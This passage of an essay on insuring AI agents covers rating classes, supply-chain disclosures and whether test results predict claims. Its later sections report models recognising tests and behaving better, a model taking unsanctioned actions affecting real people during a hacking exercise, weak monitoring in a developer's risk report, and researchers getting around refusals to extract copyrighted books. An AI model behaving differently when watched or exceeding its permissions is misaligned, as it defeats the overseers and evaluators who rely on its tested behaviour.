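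Cyber insurers saw this when they asked applicants about multi-factor authentication. According to Proeve, half of those who answered "yes" hadn't set it up properly. Michael Spence shared the 2001 economics prize with Akerlof and Stiglitz, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credits him with showing how people can prove their quality through visible actions that cost them something. The action has to cost people who lack that quality more than they would gain by it. In this example, a risky firm would pay up to $72,000 a year to pass as safe, so a written AI policy that costs $5,000 doesn't show that a firm is safe.

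A refund cap that the software enforces is better evidence. Even if Marlow installed one to get a lower premium, the cap would make Marlow safer, and the insurer should be glad to have it in the "low" class.

### Why insurers don't simply use more classes

More classes would separate more firms, but each class would have fewer claims to price from. At the shared price of $60,000, every firm's premium is $40,000 away from its expected loss. Sorting the 200 firms perfectly into two classes is clearly better, because it replaces that error with a smaller one. If the insurer priced each class from one year of its claims, chance alone would typically move the safer firms' price by about $9,000 and the riskier firms' by about $17,000.

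Suppose the insurer then splits the 100 safer firms into ten groups of ten. In a typical year, about six of the groups would have no claims and would appear to cost nothing to insure. A group with one $400,000 claim would appear to cost $40,000 per firm, twice the true cost. No group could produce the correct figure of $20,000. If the insurer priced each group on its own claims, it would charge identical firms different prices because of luck.

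In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) warns more generally that a model with too many parameters and too few claims learns accidental patterns. One remedy is to learn general patterns from larger datasets first, then use the scarce claims only to connect those patterns to losses. This has helped in property insurance, where photographs of streets improved predictions of water damage. Nobody has a comparable stock of data known to predict losses from AI agents.

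Insurers therefore need to choose their few distinctions well. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) studies how merging classes moves premiums away from the price of each policyholder's own risk. If an insurer measures this pricing error by squared error, merging two equal-sized classes whose correct prices are $80,000 apart is 16 times as bad as merging two whose prices are $20,000 apart. An insurer should separate the classes whose prices differ most and merge those whose prices are close. But the paper starts from a known risk price for every type of policyholder, and an underwriter of AI risk has to guess which prices are far apart.

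Accurate classes also have a social drawback. Blier-Wong notes that finer classification can change who has access to insurance. If the insurer correctly charges Marlow $100,000, Marlow may buy no insurance, and an airline with a $1.8 million claim would have to collect it from Marlow itself, which has $10 million in revenue. If the insurer had mistakenly charged Marlow less, the airline would at least have had an insurer to pay the claim.

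### Evidence that similar AI systems carry different risks

The invented firms differ by a factor of five. The best published evidence on how much real systems differ comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, the copyright experiment that Trout and colleagues cite. In August and September 2025 the researchers tried to get four commercial models to reproduce books almost word for word. These were their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

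| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did it comply with a plain request? |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | No |

An underwriter would find it hard to rank these models because the order depends on which users the claims come from, and testing the models can't show that. Claude reproduced the most text, but only after the researchers got around its refusals, which they didn't have to do with Gemini and Grok. Gemini and Grok therefore look worse if claims mostly come from ordinary users, while Claude looks worse if they mostly come from people determined to extract the text.

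These figures are not estimates of expected losses. Each comes from a single run on one very famous book, and Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model. They tried 11 books still in copyright, and most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. They say they are not comparing the models' overall risk.

Trout and colleagues go further and attribute the differences largely to safeguards. Cooper and Koyejo worked on both the study and Trout's paper, but the experiment can't separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of how much of the book each model had memorised. All four models are also out of date, so the figures are no use for setting a price today.

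### Underwriters' confidence and firms' own accounts

Trout and colleagues also think underwriters are overlooking differences in how well firms manage AI. Their reason is that nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's were satisfied with how firms manage it, while only one in five businesses reported mature governance.

The underwriters were even more confident than that comparison suggests. In 45% of responses to the Lloyd's Market Association survey, they said policyholders' procedures kept the risk acceptable in most cases. In another 37%, they said the procedures were good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in only 18% did they call them inadequate. Asked about AI giving clients bad professional advice, 89% chose one of the two favourable answers, although a third said they didn't know whether policyholders tested their systems adequately. Each scenario drew at most about 19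 responses, so the other 11% was probably two people.

The figure for businesses comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries. It isn't directly comparable, for several reasons:

- The Lloyd's survey defined AI so broadly that it included self-driving cars, while Deloitte's question was only about autonomous agents.
- "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature". A firm whose only agent drafts emails might control it perfectly well without a mature system of governance.
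- Only 23% of Deloitte's companies used agents even moderately, so many of the rest had little to govern.
- The underwriters were judging their own policyholders, who may be more careful than the average company. Trout and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains the whole gap.

The two surveys together don't show that underwriters are wrong. A better study would ask underwriters to rate 50 named policyholders and then send auditors to check the ratings. If the auditors found that the highly rated firms were no better than the others, the underwriters' confidence would be misplaced.

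The Lloyd's survey is better evidence of how little underwriters know about their policyholders' use of AI. The association calls insurers "remote" from that use and says it is not always clear to them whether a policyholder uses AI at all. An underwriter in that position has to fall back on revenue and headcount.

### Sorting by what the system is allowed to do

The most developed proposal for replacing those proxies is Zhu's scale of delegated authority, which runs from drafting assistants up to systems that control machinery. Zhu argues that authority affects both how often losses occur and how large they are, so the same model can be a modest risk as a drafting tool and a much greater one inside a payment system. Zhu draws the most important boundary between systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and systems that can't, a test borrowed from NIST. An underwriter can put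 that test on a form as a yes-or-no question.

Authority has a big advantage over the other ways of sorting firms because Marlow can look up what its agent has permission to do, even if it has no idea how often the agent will fail.

A firm that lies about it also risks losing cover. Zhu drafts a clause under which the policy covers only the AI systems and functions listed in it, along with their approved tools and permissions. If Marlow falsely said that staff approve every refund, it would get a cheaper policy that didn't cover refunds the agent issued alone. Like the menu of deductibles, the clause gives the buyer a reason to reveal its risk, but the buyer doesn't have to know its own odds. Zhu warns insurers not to write the clause so narrowly that an honest firm loses its cover over an ordinary model update.

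The scale underrates harm caused by words alone. Air Canada's chatbot had no power to issue a refund, and the Google feature in the Wolf River case only wrote summaries. Both would score at or near the bottom. So would a hiring tool that ranks applicants for a manager to choose from, even if it unfairly pushed thousands of people down the list. Zhu recognises that such systems can lead to claims, but treats them as outside the main purpose of cover for agents. An insurer whose E&O policy covers every kind of AI error can't ignore them so easily.

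The top of the scale is also odd because it puts all systems that act in the physical world above all purely digital ones, so a cleaning robot that might bump into a shopper ranks higher than a team of agents trading shares. Zhu's scale partly confuses how freely a system acts with how much damage it can do.

The same problem arises in the middle of the scale. Fernhill and Marlow both run agents that act alone, so they would again share a class. Fernhill's agent also fits two levels, because staff approve its larger refunds. An insurer could handle this by counting the tasks done at each level and charging more for those the agent completes alone.

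Zhu would add detail with an inventory of eight features, including the sector, the number of transactions and the importance of the decisions. Sorting each feature into just three levels would create 6,561 possible classes, far more than the number of AI policies most insurers could hope to sell. The inventory is therefore useful for describing a firm, but not for setting a separate price for each class.

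Insurers could start more simply by rating each system on its authority and on how much harm it could do in an hour before something stopped it. The second measure would separate Fernhill, at $5,000, from Marlow, at $30,000. Three levels for each measure would give only nine classes. Insurers would still have to guess how much more to charge at each level until they had claims to check against, but they would already be recording the right facts when those claims arrived.

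Fernhill could answer both questions about its own agent. It would have more trouble with Zhu's list of approved tools and connections, because it knows which services it connected but not what those services rely on.

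## How insurers could learn what an AI system depends on

A passenger who asks for a refund sees only a chat window with the airline's name on it. Suppose Fernhill rents its model through a cloud host and has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 40,000 old customer conversations. Another vendor's help-desk program sorts the messages before the agent reads them. The agent looks up bookings in the airline's system, reads fare rules on the airline's website, and pays refunds through a payment company's tool.

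Even the refund cap that made Fernhill look safer than Marlow might depend on a supplier. If the $5,000 hourly limit is a setting in the payment company's tool, an update could remove it. Fernhill would then belong in Marlow's class, though nobody at Fernhill had changed anything.

### What Fernhill and its suppliers each know

| Layer | What Fernhill knows | What only a supplier knows | How an omission misleads the underwriter |
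|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The model name it requests | Whether that name now leads to a newer version | The price reflects a version that no longer runs |
| Fine-tuning data | The conversations it supplied | What the provider used for the original training | Fernhill looks like a low privacy risk, though the conversations contain passengers' names |
| Cloud host | Its own account and region | Which other services share the same equipment | Fernhill joins a class of firms that could survive one host's outage |
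| Tools and connectors | The permissions it granted | Changes to a tool's code or default limits | An agent that can move money shares a class with agents that only read |
| Retrieved data | Which pages the agent reads | Who edited those pages, and when | An agent that reads text from strangers shares a class with agents that read only company files |
| Software with AI inside | The program's name | Whether it contains a model, and whose | Fernhill appears to depend on one model provider when it depends on two |

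Providers commonly offer a fixed model version as well as a name that always points to the newest one, and Fernhill can choose the fixed version.

AI built into other software is harder for an insurer to learn about, because Fernhill may not know there is anything to report. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes an update that adds an AI-enhanced keyboard to a tablet used for medical records. Staff may not realise that AI is now suggesting their words. An update to Fernhill's help-desk program could similarly add AI that summarises messages, and the agent would then act on a summary instead of what the passenger wrote. If Fernhill told its insurer in January that it used only one model, that could be false by March.

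Sheh and Geappen propose a taxonomy to help organisations find such gaps. It sorts everyone who affects an AI system's output into 15 roles, grouped under data, models, programs and infrastructure. The data roles are creating data, storing it, gathering it into collections and using it. In Fernhill's case, the airline writes the fare rules, a web company stores them and Fernhill uses them, so an underwriter worried about tampering would know to ask the web company who can edit the page.

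Their main example is a hospital buying a chatbot to advise its doctors. The chatbot normally uses a medical model but silently switches to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. Once the hospital knows there are two models, it can insist that the chatbot notify doctors when it switches. An insurer could ask Fernhill for the same thing.

Sheh and Geappen based the taxonomy on a review of existing frameworks and on hypothetical cases. They leave it to future work to test whether people who use it manage their risks better. Its fifteen roles would be too many for a proposal form, but the four main headings would fit easily.

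### What public documents reveal about suppliers

An insurer could also look for suppliers that an applicant didn't name. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a public map of which organisations supply, fund or work with one another. They started with 36 model providers and ran Google searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents. After they dropped organisations that rarely appeared, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

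Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most connected. Chip and computing suppliers such as TSMC were furthest upstream, meaning they supplied others more than others supplied them. The most connected 10% of companies accounted for about 80% of the connections. These figures count reported relationships rather than money, so they probably exaggerate the importance of companies that get a lot of press. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but the change they describe in one of their three measures would mean it is falling.

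The supplier chains are more useful to an underwriter than the rankings. In one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. A company that names only IBM on its form might therefore also depend on OpenAI.

To check the map, the researchers picked 50 links at random and compared them with the original documents. They confirmed every detail of 45, couldn't check four, and found one that the map had mislabeled as established or proposed. This suggests that most of the links on the map are real, but it doesn't show how many links are missing, which matters more to an insurer looking for omissions. About 80% of the links appear in only one document, so the search could easily have missed many others, and private contracts don't appear at all. The map might help an underwriter see who supplies Fernhill's cloud host, but it is unlikely to include the small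 vendor behind the help-desk program.

### What an AI bill of materials records

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts in a product. Software companies adopted the idea, and an AI bill of materials extends it to models and datasets. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names two widely used formats, the Linux Foundation's SPDX and OWASP's CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes their core abilities as comparable, so an insurer could accept either. A computer can search files in both formats, which would let an insurer find every policyholder that listed a faulty component.

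SPDX 3.0 has dedicated fields for AI models and datasets, but Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), in *AIGen*, say that practical tools for filling them in automatically are still scarce. Ecma International made CycloneDX 1.7 an international standard in *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). It covers models, outside services and the dependencies between them. Fernhill's CycloneDX file would have one entry for its model, giving the version and fine-tuning method, another for the payment service, and links showing that the agent relies on both. The format's guide to AI, OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026), came out only in March.

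Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries agreed in May on the minimum such a list should contain. Their guidance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) has 50 elements in seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the elements include its version, its producer, its known limitations and any earlier model it came from. For the whole system, they include how data moves between its parts and out to other companies' services.

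Each model should also have a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes would be excellent evidence that Fernhill was still using the model its insurer had tested. But Fernhill rents its model and never has the file, so under the guidance it should mark the hash as unknown.

The list omits a system's level of autonomy, which is more important to insurers. The working group considered including it and thought it could help people judge how much damage an attacker could do, but decided against making it a separate element. Fernhill and Marlow could therefore submit identical lists, with the same model, host and payment tool, even though only Marlow's agent can refund any amount.

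Lists also tend to be weakest where an insurer would most want detail. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 models on that platform with more than 100 downloads. The tool turns each model's public page into a bill of materials. Every list had all the required fields, so an insurer that checked only for those would have accepted all of them, even though details such as a model's limitations and safety risks were often thin or missing.

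The tool could use only what publishers had posted, so a company that listed its system's dependencies for its insurer might do better than the tool did. But these models are public, while Fernhill rents a closed one and probably knows less about it.

### A disclosure that an underwriter could use

An underwriter doesn't need all 50 elements on the G7 list, but does need a few facts that the list leaves out. Fernhill could fit on one page the answers most likely to affect its price. In this invented example, the last column gives the basis for each answer.

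| Item | Fernhill's answer on 1 December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Larch 3, version of 14 August 2026, pinned | Own settings |
| Fallback model | Larch 3 Mini, used when the main model takes over ten seconds; about 2% of tasks | Own logs |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 customer conversations, including passengers' names | Own records |
| Cloud host | One host in one region, with no backup host | Contract |
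| Permissions | Reads and changes bookings; refunds up to $200 each and $5,000 an hour without approval | Own settings; the payment company enforces the hourly cap |
| Retrieved data | The airline's fare and refund pages, which only the airline can edit | Airline's statement |
| AI in the help-desk program | Yes, but the vendor won't name the model | Withheld by vendor |
| AI in the translation service | Unknown; Fernhill asked on 10 November | No reply |
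| Logs | Messages, retrieved text, tool calls, outputs and model versions, kept for two years | Own records |
| Changes | Fernhill will tell the insurer ten days before it changes a model, adds a permission or raises a cap, and within three working days of learning that a supplier has done so | Policy condition |

Pinning a model means staying on one version until Fernhill decides to change it. This gives the insurer a stable system to assess, but Fernhill can't keep the same version forever, because providers retire old versions and a newer one may fix a security flaw. Pinning is useful mainly because Fernhill has to decide to switch versions, and can warn the insurer.

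The distinction between "unknown" and "withheld" comes from CISA, which wants the writers of these lists to say which one applies. An underwriter can respond differently to each. If the help-desk vendor is withholding the model's name, the insurer could ask the vendor directly. If nobody knows whether the translation service contains AI, Fernhill could stop sending it refund requests. The insurer should be careful about charging extra for "unknown", though, because applicants will guess if an honest "unknown" costs them more than a confident guess.

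The duty to report changes is limited so that insurers don't receive too many notices. CISA recommends a new bill of materials for every version of a program, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. Fernhill might edit its agent's instructions every working day. An insurer that received 250 notices a year would probably stop reading them and could miss the one about the refund cap.

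### Checking the answers

| Source of information | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal form | Cheap enough to use for every applicant | The applicant may not know the answer |
| Supplier's attestation, a signed statement about its own product | Comes from the company that knows | The supplier may have no duty to the insurer |
| Audit | An independent person checks | Expensive, and usually stops at Fernhill's direct suppliers |
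| Confidential third party | Can use facts that suppliers won't show insurers | Suppliers have to agree to take part |
| Legal duty | Suppliers have to answer even small customers | The insurer may have no right to see the answer |

A signature can make an attestation look more reliable than it is. According to Ecma International, a CycloneDX file can contain claims along with the evidence for them. CISA says a digital signature can assure the recipient that a component list is the one its author created, but that accuracy and completeness need separate checks. For example, a vendor could sign a list that leaves out its only AI model.

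An auditor could find some omissions by recording which outside services Fernhill's computers contact over a week and comparing that list with the disclosure. If the computers kept sending messages to a company that wasn't disclosed, Fernhill would have to explain why. This check would be fairly cheap to automate, but it would reveal only the companies Fernhill contacts directly. The auditor would see data going to the help-desk vendor, but not where the vendor sent it next.

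Insurers could learn about suppliers further up the chain through a confidential third party. Software customers already use escrow firms, which hold a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes out of business. A similar firm could hold a list of each AI supplier's own suppliers and answer narrow questions from insurers. Fernhill's insurer might ask whether the main and fallback models run in the same data centre. If they do, one power failure could stop both, and the fallback would offer less protection than the disclosure suggests. The insurer would need only a yes or no, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal where its data centres are.

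The legal duties are strongest in Europe. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 guidance with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits, how to integrate it, and broadly what data the provider trained it on. These documents would help Fernhill fill in its disclosure if it sold its agent in Europe. But the Act gives insurers no right to them and protects providers' trade secrets, so Fernhill would need permission to pass on anything confidential.

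An audit or a full technical test would cost too much for a $15,000 policy, but an insurer could probably afford the form and the automated check of outside connections.

### What a false answer can cost

In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers concluded that it used this only to protect its firewall, not its servers. The manufacturer agreed to the rescission in August and lost all cover under the policy, including for the attack.

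Because the company agreed, the court never had to decide whether the answer justified rescission. Still, the case shows that one wrong answer on a form can put a policy at risk. Fernhill could make a similar mistake if it wrote that staff approve every refund above $200 but the fallback model had never had that limit.

Fernhill could also give a false answer in good faith if a vendor had added AI without saying so. In many US states, an insurer can rescind a policy over an honest mistake if the mistake was important enough to affect its underwriting decision. Fernhill could protect itself by writing "we know of no AI in this program" instead of "this program contains no AI", because the first statement could be true even if the program did contain AI.

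Britain's Insurance Act 2015 provides a gentler remedy for mistakes that are neither deliberate nor reckless. If the insurer would have charged a higher premium, it can reduce the claim payment in proportion. Suppose Fernhill paid $15,000 but would have paid $20,000 if it had disclosed the second model. It paid 75% of the right premium, so it would receive $300,000 of a $400,000 claim. This seems a better rule for AI disclosures, because honest applicants will often be wrong about their suppliers. An insurer that threatened to cancel the whole policy over such mistakes would encourage applicants to say as little as possible.

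### Tracing a loss to one layer

An accurate disclosure describes the system before anything goes wrong, but after a loss the insurer also needs to know which part failed. In the earlier claim over misquoted fares, Fernhill would collect nothing if the exclusion for failures at the model provider applied, and $500,000 otherwise.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, which makes it hard to trace a result to one source. If an AI agent quoted $89 for an $890 seat, the wrong fare alone wouldn't show whether the fare tool returned the wrong number, the airline's web page contained a typing error, or the model dropped a digit.

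Logs could quickly rule out some of these. If the fare tool's logged reply was $89, the error began in the tool or in the source of its data. If the tool and the web page both had $890, the claims investigator still has to work out whether the error came from the provider's model or from what Fernhill added to it. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the provider's model without Fernhill's additions, looking for errors in the fine-tuning data, reviewing what the agent retrieved, and checking whether Fernhill's instructions put inappropriate pressure on the model.

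A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the investigator would have to run each prompt many times. Suppose Fernhill's full system misquotes 30 fares in 1,000.

| Misquotes per 1,000 by the provider's model alone | Likely source | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---:|---|---|
| 3 | Mostly Fernhill's additions | No |
| 15 | Both about equally | Depends on the wording |
| 30 | The provider's model | Yes |

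The policy should settle the middle case in advance, for example by applying the exclusion only if the provider's failure was the main cause. The test also requires the same version of the model. If Fernhill hadn't pinned or logged the version, the investigator might not know which one to run, and if the provider had retired it, the test couldn't be run at all. Trout and colleagues note that a web page that misled an agent may since have changed or disappeared, so Fernhill's log should include the text the agent read, not just the address.

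Courts generally expect an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so without logs, the insurer might have to pay for the provider failures it meant to exclude. It could protect itself by making logs a condition of cover, but then a small firm whose logging broke could lose a valid claim. Fernhill's lawyers might also object to such detailed records, as lawyers sometimes have after cyberattacks.

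Logs can also help settle which policy pays, because, as Leung and colleagues observe, people could describe the same AI loss as a bad model output, a compromised tool, a vendor's failure or a person's decision to trust the system. Trout and colleagues accept that most claims will be too small to justify a careful investigation, but want the logs to exist for the few that do.

### What a good list still leaves out

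Model providers will keep some things secret. Sheh and Geappen say that most sellers of foundation models take a "trust us" approach and tell customers little or nothing about their own suppliers. For many risks, insurers don't need every detail. Fernhill's insurer can price the risk of wrong refunds without knowing how the provider trained the model, as long as it knows the version and hears about changes. Copyright is different because the likelihood of a claim depends partly on the training data, and a provider facing lawsuits has good reason not to disclose what was in it.

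A detailed disclosure could also help an attacker by revealing which web pages Fernhill's agent trusts and how much the agent can refund in an hour. An insurer with 5,000 of these disclosures would itself be a tempting target. The insurer could reduce the danger by keeping only the answers it uses in pricing and leaving the full lists with policyholders until there is a claim.

Some suppliers will stay unknown even if Fernhill is honest. CISA wants a bill of materials to include indirect components as well as direct ones, with no minimum depth, but Fernhill can follow the chain only until a supplier stops answering. An insurer could ask for more detail about suppliers whose failure would be expensive, such as the company behind the payment tool, than about those that probably matter little, such as the company that supplies the chat window's fonts.

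Even a complete list of what a system depends on wouldn't show how often the system fails. Suppose Fernhill's main model issues a wrong refund once in 10,000 tasks and its fallback model once in 500. If Fernhill handles two million tasks a year and 2% go to the fallback, the main model makes 196 wrong refunds and the fallback makes 80. An underwriter who didn't know about the fallback would expect 200 in total rather than 276. With the list, the underwriter would know the fallback existed, but would still have to test it to learn that it fails 20 times as often as the main model.

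## Whether test results predict insured losses

Suppose the underwriter tests both of Fernhill's models and confirms those failure rates. Trout and colleagues would put the rates into the premium formula as "quasi-actuarial data", in place of the claims history that Fernhill lacks. That works only if test failures help predict claims, and they might not for several reasons.

### From a wrong answer to a claim

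Suppose testers run 10,000 conversations with Fernhill's agent and count 40 wrong answers of any kind, from a misstated baggage limit to a refund the airline didn't owe. At that rate, the agent would give 8,000 wrong answers in a year of two million tasks.

The rate in real use will match the rate in testing only if the test resembles real use. Testers tend to write complete, sensible messages, whereas a passenger at a departure gate might send half a sentence and a blurry photo of a boarding pass. The agent also has to behave the same way in the test as it does with customers, which is getting harder to assume.

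The insurer then needs to know how many wrong answers lead to claims. Most don't, because few passengers sue over a baggage limit and even fewer complain about a refund that was too large. Fernhill's rating class implied 0.02 claims a year, or one claim for every 400,000 wrong answers. If the true rate were one in 40,000, Fernhill would have ten times as many claims. Testing the agent can't establish this rate, because it depends on how passengers, airlines and their lawyers react.

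### Ranking firms is easier than pricing them

Suppose Marlow handles as many tasks as Fernhill, but its agent gives twice as many wrong answers. At $400,000 a claim, these are the two firms' expected losses:

| | Fernhill | Marlow |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 test conversations | 4 | 8 |
| Expected loss if one wrong answer in 400,000 leads to a claim | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected loss if one in 40,000 does | $80,000 | $160,000 |

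The insurer could rank the firms correctly and still get both prices wrong by a factor of ten. Car insurers can do a lot with a good ranking because they already know roughly what all their drivers cost together and mainly have to divide that total among the drivers, whereas AI insurers don't know the total.

Even the ranking could be wrong if the test counts mistakes but the claims come from a few very expensive ones. If Marlow's agent gave only three wrong answers per 1,000, it would beat Fernhill's on the test, but without a refund cap, Marlow could still lose six times as much as Fernhill in one weekend.

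### What a clean test can rule out

An agent might also pass every test. If it fails each task with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks would still pass 3,000 trials in a row about one time in 20, so 3,000 trials without a failure can't exclude that rate.

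The next table applies the bound to Fernhill's two million tasks a year. The last two columns show the highest yearly loss that is plausible given the test result.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | If each failure costs $5 | If each failure costs $50,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
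| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $100,000 |

For $5 mistakes, 3,000 trials are plenty. The three million trials needed for $50,000 mistakes would cost $300,000 at ten cents each, nearly twice the $160,000 premium calculated earlier. A single failure would raise the bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need another 1.7 million trials to bring it back to one in a million.

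Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of trials needed by testing parts separately. Suppose Fernhill loses $50,000 only if its agent starts issuing a run of wrong refunds and the hourly cap also fails. If the agent and the cap each went through 3,000 trials without a failure, the insurer could put each failure rate below about one in 1,000, and the chance of both failing together below about one in a million. That takes 6,000 trials instead of three million, but it assumes the two failures have separate causes. An update that made the payment tool read dollars as cents could cause the wrong refunds and also keep the cap from catching them.

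### How consistent current models are

The formula also assumes independent trials, but recent evidence suggests that repeated tests of an AI model often aren't independent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times, without tools.

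The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
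| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points when scored on a single try, and by 29 points when it has to be right on every try. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon rank in the opposite order on the second measure, though the gap between them is well within the margin of error.

GPT-6.2 Astra gets 16 in a row right more often than its single-try accuracy would suggest. If its mistakes fell at random, it would do so only about 70% of the time, but it makes nearly all of them on the same few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. An agent like that would give the same wrong answer to every passenger who asked a particular question, and a tester who never asked that question would miss the error.

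Small changes in wording can also matter. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three wrong only 11 times in total. If Fernhill's testers wrote 300 messages and sent each one ten times, they would run 3,000 trials, but for many kinds of mistake these would be equivalent to closer to 300 independent trials.

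These percentages are weak evidence of how often Fernhill's agent will fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The models did better on text, where the nine best got all 16 right in 83% to 97% of families.

The study does show how much test results depend on the model's settings. Most of these models have adjustable reasoning effort, and higher effort costs more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 right in 67.6% of families at its highest setting and 35.3% at low effort. A vendor could pass the insurer's test at high effort and then run its agent at low effort to save money, so the policy should specify the effort setting.

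Grading is another source of error. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to mark the answers. A second model checked the answers marked wrong and flagged some as possibly right, about 0.3% of all answers. That hardly matters when comparing models, but it is three times the one-in-1,000 failure rate an insurer might be trying to confirm. The insurer would worry even more about wrong answers marked right, which the check didn't cover.

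### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, reported more signs than before that the model detected when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its argument, the possibility that such detection is more common than the company believes.

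The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and some of its usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. An insurer can reasonably charge less for the newer models if the reason is training, but if it is awareness, the improvement may disappear in use.

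This probably matters less for ordinary errors, since a model that misreads a fare table will presumably misread it whether or not anyone is checking. It matters more when the model breaks rules to finish a task, because it might do that only when nothing suggests anyone will check.

Fernhill's insurer could avoid much of the problem by grading a random sample of real conversations from the agent's logs. These conversations involve real tasks at real settings, and the agent can't have behaved differently because it recognised a test. This works only for a product that already has customers, and a sample of 3,000 is still too small for the insurer to learn much about rare disasters.

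### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published one of the more detailed outside checks of a developer's safety evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low.

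METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. The low rating is a poor basis for a multi-year price, since a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

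Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An underwriter with only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it made no redactions.

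Outsiders could see less of the evidence behind METR's next assessment, which was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publishes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave an insurer relying on METR's judgment with few ways to check it.

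Safeguards can also have gaps that no one notices. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. An insurer that gave a discount for that filter would have been giving credit for protection that was partly missing.

### What cyber insurers have learned from claims

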